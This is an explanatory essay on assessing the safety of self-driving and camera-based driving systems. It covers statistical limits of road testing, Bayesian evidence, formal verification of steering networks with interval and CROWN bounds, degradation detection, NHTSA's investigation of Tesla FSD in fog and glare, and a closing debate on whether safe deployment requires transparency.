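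Testers can also count events that are more frequent than deaths, such as crashes. A fleet could demonstrate a human-like crash rate in 1.6 million miles, but this would be little evidence about its death rate unless its crashes were about as deadly as those of human drivers, which cause one death per 174 reported crashes. A car could avoid nearly all parking bumps and still occasionally drive into a pedestrian at full speed. Manufacturers often count disengagements, when a human driver takes over, but Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that extrapolating the trend in disengagements is useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims.

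Simulation can cover far more miles than road testing. According to Zhao and colleagues, the driverless-car company Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, compared with about 20 million on roads. However, simulated miles provide evidence only about the kinds of failure that the simulator reproduces. Another billion simulated miles would not reveal a camera failure caused by a type of glare that the simulator doesn't render.

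Testers can save time in a simulator by importance sampling: they show dangerous scenes more often than they occur in reality and correct for this afterwards. If pedestrians step out at night 1,000 times as often in the test as in reality, each resulting failure counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method depends on knowing how common the scenes are. If such pedestrians are 10 times as common as assumed, the estimated rate of these failures is a tenth of the true rate.

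### Starting from prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. Zhao and colleagues object that developers have other evidence, for example from verifying a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle. They express this evidence as a prior belief, which they then update with the test results.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident before any road test that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The remaining 10 per cent of probability could be spread over higher death rates in many ways. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which means they assume the spread least favourable to the car. If the test produces no deaths, this places the 10 per cent at a death rate just above the human rate, because a car with that rate fails the requirement but is more likely than any worse car to complete the test without a death.

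The odds of a safe car therefore start at 9 to 1. To reach 95 per cent confidence, they have to rise to 19 to 1. Each mile without a death multiplies them by about e^(p − ε), where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it, so the required distance is

n = ln(19 / 9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of the RAND figure. But if the assessor starts with 10 per cent confidence, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes 476 million miles. The method also requires more miles than the RAND calculation when people die. After 43 deaths, it takes 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20 per cent below the human one, even with the optimistic prior belief, compared with 5 billion in the RAND calculation.

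The saving is therefore only as well founded as the prior belief. A safety subsystem that developers can verify by conventional means might help justify that belief, but InterFuser's collisions despite its safety module show that merely adding a subsystem is not enough. Ninety per cent confidence in such a low death rate would be hard to justify for a system that depends entirely on a learned network. Strigini, one of the paper's co-authors, concedes in his exchange with Jones that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence one had before it.

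### Repeated images and changing conditions

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. Consecutive video frames are not, because they show almost the same scene. Suppose a network makes no errors on 3,000 frames from 10 scenes, and it either handles a whole scene correctly or fails throughout. Counting each frame as a trial gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. Counting each scene as a trial instead raises that limit to 26 per cent.

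Salako and Muhammad count each decision by a monitor that can intervene in a car's driving as one trial. They acknowledge that even these trials are only approximately independent. Assessors can relax the independence assumption, as the title of *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) indicates, but they must still account for how strongly the results depend on each other.

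Assessors also need to know what kind of failure occurred. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 4 errors in 50,000 decisions. Two are unnecessary interventions and two are missed dangers. If the log records only "4 errors", an assessor can't tell how often the monitor misses a danger. Salako and Muhammad show that assessments based on such records can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

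Test conditions also have to match those of future use. A million miles without a failure in a dry city is little evidence that a car will be safe in snow. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) examine a favourable change, in which a car tested in autumn and winter is then used in spring and summer in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of the first period and 9 per cent of the second, so an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car will be at least as safe in the second. They calculate that 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the colder months replace about 120 from the warmer ones.

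How much weight to give old evidence is uncertain. In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the assessor starts with 80 per cent confidence, or odds of 4 to 1, that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. By the odds calculation above, after 200 new failure-free scenarios the assessor can be guaranteed only about 83 per cent confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000. The researchers report 84.4 per cent without any old evidence, which is more than their stated assumptions allow. The error doesn't affect their general point that old evidence still counts after a change, but much less than new evidence.

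### What an update does to earlier evidence

Updating the model can invalidate the evidence even if the roads stay the same. Fine-tuning a ViT may change all its weights, and fixing errors on one kind of image can cause errors on another. The miles driven by the old version count as evidence for the new one only to the extent that the assessor has reason to believe the new version is no worse.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this belief matters. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The table gives the additional death-free miles that the new version would need to support the same claim.

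| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Additional miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of only 1 per cent adds 19 million miles. The last row requires more than the 69 million miles that the old version needed in total, because the assessor had 90 per cent confidence in the old version's design, while the calculation assumes only that the new version is probably no worse. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, the old version could be excellent and the new one dangerous, and no amount of driving by the old version can rule this out. An assessor with equally good evidence about the new design could start again and would need 69 million miles.

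Frequent updates can therefore prevent even a large fleet from accumulating enough evidence. Jones's 100,000 cars would drive about 52 million miles a month. With a new version every month, no version would reach 275 million miles. A manufacturer would have to show that most updates don't affect safety, which is difficult when retraining has changed the whole network.

### Proof by calculating with intervals

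Formal verification avoids the need to sample. A verifier gives the network a range of values for each input, rather than a single image, and calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible output.

Take a layer with two inputs, the brightness of two pixels. Pixel a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and pixel b between 0.1 and 0.3. The layer has two neurons, both with the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0:

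h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a + 0.4)

To find the smallest value of a − b, the verifier combines the smallest a with the largest b, which gives 0.1. The largest value is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The verifier treats the second neuron the same way, and the next layer adds the two results.

| Quantity | Calculated range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
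| h₁ + h₂ | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

The ranges are exact after one layer, but the range for the sum is seven times too wide. It includes 0.8, which would require both neurons to reach their maximum at once. This is impossible, because h₁ is largest when a − b is large and h₂ is largest when a − b is small. The intervals don't record this relationship. A third layer would start with the inflated range and add further errors, so the bounds usually loosen with depth.

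The calculated range may be too wide but never too narrow. If a safe output has to stay below 1, the calculation proves that this network is safe for all the inputs in the set. If the limit is 0.6, the proof fails even though the true maximum is only 0.5, so a failed proof is not evidence that a network is dangerous.

Verifiers can preserve some of the relationships by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. This is how CROWN, a widely used method, works. The value z that enters the second ReLU lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and over this range

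z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75(z + 0.1)

Since z = 0.4 − (a − b), the sum is at least (a − b) + z = 0.4 and at most 0.375 + 0.25(a − b), which never exceeds 0.5. Here the method finds the exact range. In a larger network, the gap between the lines and the true function usually adds some error at each neuron whose input can be positive or negative.

Another remedy is to cut the input range into pieces and bound each one separately. This works well for a single variable, but for a photograph with 150,528 numbers, cutting each range in half would produce 2^150,528 pieces.

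### A proof about steering in fog and darkness

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (September 2026) applied CROWN to networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. They wanted to know how far fog, night or a low sun could change the steering, including at levels of these conditions they had not driven in.

They avoided the problem of too many inputs by describing each disturbance with one number. In the CARLA simulator, they captured a clear and a degraded image from exactly the same position and blended them:

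x(s) = x_clear + s(x_cond − x_clear), 0 ≤ s ≤ 1

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in clear weather and 0.5 in fog, it has a brightness of 0.65 at s = 0.5. The verifier then had to check only the range of s. The researchers divided that range into 16 pieces at each position and bounded the steering for each piece. With four pieces, one bound had been 7 per cent above the safety limit.

A blend of two images may differ from what a camera would see in half as much fog. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a physical formula for fog, which produced images that looked similar to the simulator's but made the network react much more strongly. They left out rain because the simulator renders it with random variation, which a blend can't represent.

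The networks were small, with three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. For each of two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial road, the researchers trained one network on clear images and another on all four conditions. They trained these smaller networks to imitate a larger one that they did not verify. The car drove at a constant 20 miles per hour, and the network controlled only the steering.

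To decide how much steering error is acceptable, the researchers calculated how far a constant error Δδ moves the car sideways within a time T:

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

Here v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. The car had 0.668 metres of free space on each side. With T = 1.85 seconds, a value the researchers fitted to test drives on the highway, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up all this space. The researchers certified a network if no combination of disturbance strengths at each position could push its average steering error over the whole route beyond this limit.

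Each proof took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving the same case in the simulator. On the arterial road, the proof covered every combination of strengths at 133 positions. Testing only 10 strengths at each position would require 10¹³³ drives.

The table compares the proofs with simulated drives at full strength. It leaves out the four cases in clear weather, where the disturbance is zero by definition.

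| | Stayed in lane | Left its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | 2 | 5 |

The car stayed in its lane in all five certified cases, which is encouraging for such a small sample. It also stayed in its lane in two uncertified cases, one in fog and one at night, both with the arterial-road network trained on all four conditions. The researchers found patterns of changing fog or darkness along the route that pushed the average error over the limit, so loose bounds were not the reason these two cases went uncertified. The simulated drives had not included such patterns because the simulator keeps the disturbance constant.

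The study's title refers to failures between the test cases, but the evidence for these is preliminary. For the clear-trained network on the arterial road, the average error was 0.69 of the limit in full fog and 1.01 at 41 per cent strength. With a low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at 60 per cent. Ghalan and colleagues use the higher errors at intermediate strengths to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions, but they drove the car at full strength, where the average error was within the limit. The intermediate strengths can't have caused those failures, so the safety limit must not account for something about the actual drives. The researchers have not yet driven the car at intermediate strengths.

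### Why attention is harder to bound

None of these networks contained attention, so the results don't show that the method works for a ViT of any size. ViT-B/16 also has about 71 times as many neuron values as the largest steering network. Each of its 12 MLPs has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron takes a separate value for each of 197 tokens, for a total of about 7.3 million values. Ghalan and colleagues found that greater depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider, even among ReLU networks with the same number of neurons.

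Attention is harder to bound than an ordinary layer because it multiplies queries by keys, which both depend on the image, rather than multiplying an uncertain input by a fixed weight. Suppose a query and a key both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives their product a range of −1 to 1, although x² can't be negative. Straight-line bounds don't solve this completely, because a product of two variables forms a curved surface. Even the best flat bound above or below this surface leaves a gap that reaches half the product of the two ranges' widths, so doubling both widths quadruples the gap. Each attention score in ViT-B/16 adds up 64 such products.

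Softmax then makes every attention weight depend on all the scores in its row. In the three-token example from the beginning, the scores were 0 for the class token, 2 for the patch with the pedestrian and 1 for the empty road. If each score can vary by ±0.5, the pedestrian's weight can lie anywhere between 0.42 and 0.84, and the road's between 0.11 and 0.47. The weights can't all be at their maximum at once, because they have to add up to 1. A verifier that treats them separately calculates a range of 4.4 to 9.4 for the second number in the output, while the true range is 5.1 to 8.7. Both ranges assume fixed values, but in a real ViT the values also vary with the image, so the verifier has to bound another set of products, those of the weights and the values.

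Layer normalisation causes a similar problem because the standard deviation it divides by depends on the image. Uncertainty about one patch can also spread to every token in a single attention step. Limiting the disturbance to one number, as Ghalan and colleagues did, would make the input set just as simple for a ViT, but the verifier would still have to track its effect through all these operations.

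### A proved range is not yet safe driving

Even a tight bound proves only the property that someone wrote down. The steering certificates prove a limit on how far a network's output can move from its own output on a clear image. A network that steers towards the kerb in clear weather would get a perfect certificate if fog didn't change its steering. The researchers therefore also checked that each network could drive in clear conditions. In one certified case, with a low sun, the car still used the entire margin of 0.668 metres, partly because it already strayed by 0.4 metres in clear weather.

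Averaging over the route can also hide a dangerous error. If fog produced a steering error of ten times the limit at 10 consecutive positions and had no effect at the other 123, the average would be 100/133, or 0.75 of the limit, so the network could be certified. The car would leave its lane in about 0.6 seconds, according to the study's formula. Ghalan and colleagues chose the average because testing the single worst image had rejected networks that drove well. A limit on the average over a few seconds might be a better compromise, but they did not report one.

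The proof also covers only the recorded camera positions. Once a car drifts sideways, the camera captures the road from a new angle, and the next steering command depends on an image outside the verified set. To prove that the car stays in its lane, a verifier would have to account for the car's movement and every resulting view. It would also need a mathematical description of everything that might appear on the road, including all the ways a pedestrian can look at night. Nobody has such a description, although there is a formula for blending two images of the same street.

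Ghalan and colleagues present their certificates as one part of a safety case, not as approval for road use. The certificates are most useful for questions engineers can state precisely, such as whether a given change in brightness can alter the steering by more than a degree. For rare events nobody has described in advance, engineers still depend on driving experience, which has statistical limits.

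## Recognising when the camera cannot see

Ghalan and colleagues could prove limits on steering errors in fog because they controlled how much fog the images contained. A car on the road has to detect for itself when sensor input, such as camera images, has become too poor for the system to work, so that it can warn the driver, slow down or hand over control. This function is called degradation detection.

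The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, sent the carmaker Tesla a letter titled *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter does not count difficult conditions that a vehicle can deal with. Wipers can deal with general rain, headlights with darkness, and a change of exposure with some bright light. Fog, airborne dust and strong sun glare are harder to remove.

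### Degraded, uncertain and unfamiliar images

A classifier's confidence is an unreliable warning that the camera cannot see, because it only compares the possible answers with each other and can stay high when the image contains too little information for any of them. Engineers often calculate confidence by applying softmax to the class scores and taking the highest result. If the scores are 5 for "empty road" and 1 for "pedestrian", the confidence in "empty road" is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹), or 0.98. Dense fog that hides a pedestrian can produce the same scores, because a grey image without a visible person looks more like an empty road than like a pedestrian.

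Detection of unfamiliar input compares an image with the training data instead. In a simple version, developers record the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each number in the model's embedding over the training images. For a new image with the embedding z, they calculate the distance

D = √(Σᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²)

If an embedding has two numbers with means of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, an image at (2.5, 6) has a distance of 0.71 from the mean, with each difference divided by its standard deviation. An image at (5, 6) has a distance of 3.04 and is much less typical. For ViT-B/16, developers could use the 768 numbers of the final class token as the embedding.

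An unfamiliar image may still be perfectly clear, and a degraded one may be familiar.

| Image | Degraded? | Unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|
| Horse-drawn carriage in clear daylight, absent from the training images | No | Yes |
| Dense fog, common in the training images | Yes | No |
| Dust cloud, absent from the training images | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian half hidden by a van, common in the training images | No | No |

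In the last case, the model may have low confidence even though the camera works well. Developers face a trade-off in the second case. Adding thousands of foggy pictures to the training data may help the car drive in light fog, but also makes fog familiar to the model, so the distance D becomes less useful for recognising when fog is too dense.

A little evidence suggests that a ViT's activations can reveal abnormal conditions. Li and colleagues' simple detector, built from reference statistics, caught every faulty ViT. It also wrongly flagged one of only three sound models, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. Most of the planted faults were in the weights, and the detector used statistics from many images. Recognising real fog or glare from a few frames within seconds, as a car must, is a different and probably harder task.

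### Missed warnings and false alarms

A degradation detector typically calculates a score and triggers a warning when the score exceeds a threshold. The table shows how an invented detector might perform at three thresholds over 10,000 minutes of driving, including 100 minutes when the cameras are too impaired for safe driving.

| Threshold | Impaired minutes with a warning | Impaired minutes missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
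|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 85 | 15 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 97 | 3 | 990 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 12 more impaired minutes at the price of 891 more false alarms. Which threshold is best depends on how much worse a missed warning is than a false alarm. If it is k times as bad, the total cost is

cost = k × (missed warnings) + (false alarms)

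The threshold of 0.7 has the lowest cost (399) when k = 20, and the threshold of 0.5 has the lowest cost (1,290) when k = 100. But the cost of a false alarm isn't fixed, because drivers who get ten false warnings for every correct one may stop reacting to warnings.

Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here. A detector that never warns is right in 99 per cent of the minutes, while the one that catches 97 of the 100 impaired minutes is right in only 90 per cent.

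A warning also has to come early enough. Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) enters strong glare 150 metres before a stationary vehicle. The detector recognises the glare after 2 seconds, and the warning appears 1.5 seconds later, when the car is 62.5 metres from the vehicle. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, 25 metres remain for braking. At 8 m/s², stopping takes 39 metres, so the car hits the vehicle at 54 km/h. If the warning had appeared as soon as the detector recognised the glare, the driver could have stopped with more than 20 metres to spare. Both cases would count as successes in a test that checks only whether the detector recognises the glare.

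### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. According to NHTSA, it relies only on cameras and software to respond to the road ahead. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. It developed a degradation detection system at the same time and installed it in new and existing cars through a software update.

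On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026, the agency closed the evaluation with a new summary under the same title (2026) and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, described in a companion summary (2026).

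| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents to analyse |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Suspected defect | The system does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The system does not detect its degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The vehicle figures cover cars equipped with FSD, not cars found to have a defect. In investigating the suspected defect, NHTSA first asked how FSD responds to poor visibility in general, and now focuses on whether FSD recognises poor visibility and gives the driver enough time to respond.

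In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, "and/or" gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla would have to improve the detector if it missed glare, for example, but change the rules for alerts if the detector recognised the glare in time and the alert came late. It isn't clear from NHTSA's public summaries which of these happened in which crash. The agency found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

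Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an article in the trucking press, states more strongly that the update would have affected about a third of the crashes. An update can affect a crash by producing an earlier warning without preventing the collision.

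Tesla's estimate leaves several explanations open for the other six crashes. The updated detector might still not recognise the condition, for example, or might recognise it too late for the driver to act. Anyone repairing the system would need to know which. In March 2026, NHTSA also didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about both the original and the updated detector. Those concerns justify further investigation but do not yet establish that either is defective.

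### Tesla's side

According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Whether this is plausible depends on where the image loses its detail. Suppose a camera sensor returns values from 0 to 4,095, and the image software turns every value above 3,000 into pure white. A car with a value of 3,400 in front of a sky with a value of 3,700 disappears from the processed image, but a network that receives the sensor values could still distinguish the two. If glare pushes both values to 4,095, the sensor itself has lost the difference. Sensor values are similarly limited when dust or fog blocks the light from the car ahead. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description and test results.

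Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also defended dropping radar. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful information, so cameras alone are safer. A second sensor does complicate the software, which has to decide which sensor to trust when they disagree. Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, replies that such radars are now widely available. None of this establishes whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

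Tesla's broader defence rests on collision statistics. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figures for major collisions, in which an airbag deploys. Cars with FSD engaged travelled between 5.1 and 5.7 million miles per major collision, compared with Tesla's estimate of 699,000 miles for the average American car. Teslas driven manually with active safety features travelled about 2.1 million miles per major collision. Manually driven Teslas are the fairer comparison, and FSD's advantage over them is a factor of about 2.4 to 2.7. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a Reuters investigation and calls the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

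Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence of how safely FSD drives in fog and glare. If 1 per cent of all miles had poor visibility and FSD crashed ten times as often on those miles as on the rest, its overall crash rate would be only 9 per cent higher than if visibility made no difference (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09).

### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

The 24 requests NHTSA sent Tesla on 2 July 2026 amount to a fairly detailed list of what an outside investigator needs to diagnose a failure of degradation detection.

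To establish what the system is supposed to do, NHTSA asks which conditions it recognises, which make it hand over control, and which it cannot recognise. Suppose dust caused a crash and the system gave no warning. If Tesla lists dust as a condition the system recognises, the system failed to do what its developers intended. If Tesla lists dust as unrecognisable, the detector behaved as expected, and the investigator should ask why FSD was available in dusty places and what Tesla told drivers about it.

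NHTSA also wants to know how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. An investigator can compare these distances with the car's stopping distance. If FSD detects a stationary car at 40 metres in fog, reacts within 1 second and brakes at 8 m/s², it can stop in time only below about 67 km/h. A car that drives faster than this in such fog can't stop in time, even if its detector recognises the fog.

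To find where the time before a crash goes, the agency asks for four separate intervals:

- from the first appearance of the fog or glare to its recognition
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from recognition to the alert
- from the alert to disengagement

In the example with the stationary vehicle, these figures would show that the alert came 1.5 seconds after recognition and that an alert without this delay would have left enough time to stop and avoid the crash.

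NHTSA's most detailed questions concern two components that Tesla calls the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, NHTSA requests the size of the training, validation and test sets, and the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in them. If a test set contains 10,000 images of fog and 5 of dust, a good overall result is almost no evidence that the component works in dust. A lack of dust images in the training set would also suggest that a failure in dust was a learned error, which Tesla could try to correct with more examples.

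Tesla also has to supply ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. An investigator can check whether an image labelled "fog" contains fog. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, ten examples have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. If only 2 per cent are wrong, the chance is 18 per cent, so the sample is likely to expose frequent labelling mistakes but not rare ones.

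NHTSA asks Tesla for the number of correct warnings, false alarms, missed warnings and correct silences, and for the threshold in use. An investigator can calculate every rate in the invented example above from these four counts. The agency also asks whether Tesla changed the thresholds because of photon counting. New image processing can shift the detector's scores, so a threshold that worked well before may produce too many missed warnings or false alarms.

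In another request, NHTSA asks how Tesla's updates since April 2023 reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs Tesla observed with each reduction. Raising the detector's threshold reduces unnecessary braking but causes more missed warnings. Customers would notice and appreciate the reduced braking, but would hardly notice the additional missed warnings until one mattered. An investigator can use error counts from before and after an update to tell whether the detector improved or Tesla only moved the threshold.

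For each crash, Tesla has to state which version of FSD the car was running and whether it had the Vision Failsafe Ranker or photon counting. Without this information, nobody can tell whether a crash is evidence against the old detector or the new one. NHTSA also asks Tesla to define "regressions", a measure Tesla often uses in internal documents on system performance. If the definition changed between versions, fewer regressions might not mean the system improved.

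Even a correct and timely detection is useless if the driver doesn't notice the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and requests any studies of the effect on safety. The agency also lists 15 public statements, including Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believes such a claim may see the fog and still not take over.

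Driver monitoring offers limited protection when the road cameras cannot see. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), Tesla's manual says the camera-based monitoring does not activate in poor light or when the driver wears sunglasses. Many drivers put on sunglasses in low sun, when glare is also most likely to affect the road cameras.

The request that has attracted the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had given NHTSA. The agency now wants all related messages, tests and reports because it considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek argues that the document almost certainly analyses situations that radar caught and cameras missed, but the document is not public and this is a guess based on its title.

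NHTSA asks for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, which would allow it to calculate crashes per mile, but not for the mileage in fog, dust or glare. Without that, it could not calculate the crash rate in those conditions, which would be 100 times higher if nine crashes had occurred over 100,000 miles rather than 10 million.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline for the request about false detections to 23 September because Tesla needed more time to find studies on whether its changes had worked (NHTSA, 2026). Digital Trends lists no finding or recall from the investigation in its overview of events up to mid-October 2026. An engineering analysis usually takes 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* (2026), so this one would end in September 2027. NHTSA may then seek a recall or close the case without finding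 a defect.

### Why these crashes are hard to explain

The cameras may be part of the problem. NHTSA says the camera-based system's performance "degrades significantly" in glare and airborne obscurants, but its public summaries don't show how much useful information the images still contained before each crash. The July letter requests videos with and without the system's annotations, which could help settle this. If a person can see the vehicle ahead in the plain video but the annotations don't mark it, the software probably failed to use information the camera captured. If the person can't see it either, a better network might not have helped, and Tesla would have to consider another sensor, a lower speed or an earlier warning. This test is imperfect because the recorded video may differ from the data the network received.

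The public evidence most strongly supports the claim that warnings were inadequate. NHTSA based its conclusion on a review of individual crashes, and Tesla's own estimate for the update implies that warnings could have been better in some of them. But NHTSA has not finished its analysis, and the public cannot check the crash data.

Inconsistent labels make it hard even to count the crashes. If three crashes in low sun are labelled "glare", "sun" and "rear-end collision", a search for "glare" will find only one of them. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

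A search that relies on the detector's own alerts would be worse, because it would leave out crashes in which the detector missed poor visibility. NHTSA does not state in its summaries how Tesla searched. The agency's definition in the July letter avoids this omission by including crashes in which a later assessment or a customer's complaint mentions poor visibility, even if the car did not detect it.

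Confidentiality hinders the public much more than NHTSA, which receives the unredacted files. In *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep its marked answers confidential permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and malicious people could use them to damage its brand. Similar requests cover Tesla's presentation on photon counting (July 2025) and data on 22 reported incidents (December 2025). In *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), NHTSA recorded that one of Tesla's answers has no public version. Land Line counted 55 documents on the investigation's page and found that nearly all were either fully redacted or requests for redaction. Independent researchers therefore cannot check how Tesla arrived at three crashes out of nine.

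The documents contain no evidence that an opaque network has delayed the investigation, although it may have. They also don't identify the type of network in FSD, so they don't establish that a vision transformer caused any of the crashes. NHTSA asks for a detailed description of the software logic that detects poor visibility, but not for the network's weights or activations. Tesla can answer most of the 24 requests from logs, test results and design records without interpreting the network. Interpretation would become necessary if the videos showed a vehicle that anyone could recognise but FSD never detected. An investigator would then have to find out why the network missed it, using the same methods, with the same limitations, as for any other learned error.

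## Whether safe deployment requires transparency

NHTSA could put most of its questions to Tesla without examining a neural network. That is awkward for a common view in safety debates, which holds that nobody should deploy a safety-critical system whose workings nobody understands. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Testing cannot find all of a system's rare failures.
2. Preventing a failure from happening again requires knowing its cause.
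3. A system's outputs often fit several different causes.

Supporters conclude that safe deployment requires transparency, meaning access to enough information about how a system reaches its outputs to serve a stated purpose, such as diagnosis or audit.

The first premise is well supported. Demonstrating even a human-like death rate takes 275 million miles of driving without a death, and updating the model can invalidate that evidence. But the premise shows only that some failures will remain after testing. Looking inside the model would not reveal them all either. In the repairs of learned errors described earlier, researchers started from causes they already knew.

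The second premise is too strong. An operator can correct a flipped bit by reloading the weights, without finding out which bit flipped. Filiot and colleagues weakened the hospital signatures in pathology models without identifying the features responsible. If a car can recognise dense fog, its maker could also prevent crashes there by making the system unavailable, without determining whether the camera or the network was at fault.

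Still, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model without a diagnosis can do more harm than the original fault. This supports a weaker premise, that engineers must know enough to choose a measure that works. To switch a function off in fog, they need to know only the conditions in which it fails. To retrain the model, they need to know which images are missing from the training data, and to edit its weights, they need to know where the fault is.

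The third premise is true of a single output, such as the steering angle of 0 degrees in the earlier pedestrian example. But engineers can collect more outputs, and each well-chosen experiment rules out some causes. When experiments leave two causes open, the missing information may be easy to get. Suppose a car misses pedestrians on wet roads because of either damaged weights or a lack of suitable training images. Testing on more photographs of wet roads might never show which is the cause, but comparing checksums would show within seconds whether the weights had changed.

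The argument therefore supports access to weights, logs, training data and earlier versions of the model, but not a duty to explain every decision. It also depends on the unstated premise that people with access can find the cause of a failure. That is often false for a ViT, since even its developers may not know what some of its tokens contain.

### Medicines and human drivers

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on both because experience and trials showed the drugs help. Some philosophers of medicine argue that an opaque diagnostic system should be judged the same way, by whether it works. If it detects more tumours than a simpler model, a hospital that insists on the simpler one will miss tumours it could have found.

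These philosophers add that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long removed far more breast tissue than necessary because a plausible theory of how cancer spreads implied that this would prevent its return. Clinical trials refuted the theory. Many people also expected high doses of vitamins to protect against disease. Researchers stopped one trial of people at high risk of lung cancer early when those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than the control group.

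Supporters and opponents of a transparency requirement can both cite a case from pneumonia care. A neural network trained on hospital records ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The records were correct, but the patients with asthma had survived because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the ranking to decide who could go home would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a less accurate but more transparent model, in which they could see and adjust the weight given to asthma. Opponents reply that the network predicted who dies under current care, which was all its data could support. They would restrict each system to the exact task it was tested for. That would also have prevented the harm, but only if someone had noticed that deciding whom to admit is a different task from predicting deaths.

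The comparison with medicines has two weaknesses. Aspirin tablets keep the same active ingredient, so old trials remain valid, while a developer can replace a model's weights overnight. Trials of medicines also measure what happens to patients, which tests of medical AI often don't. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, points out that regulators had cleared dozens of systems based on studies done before clinical use, without evidence of how the systems affected patients.

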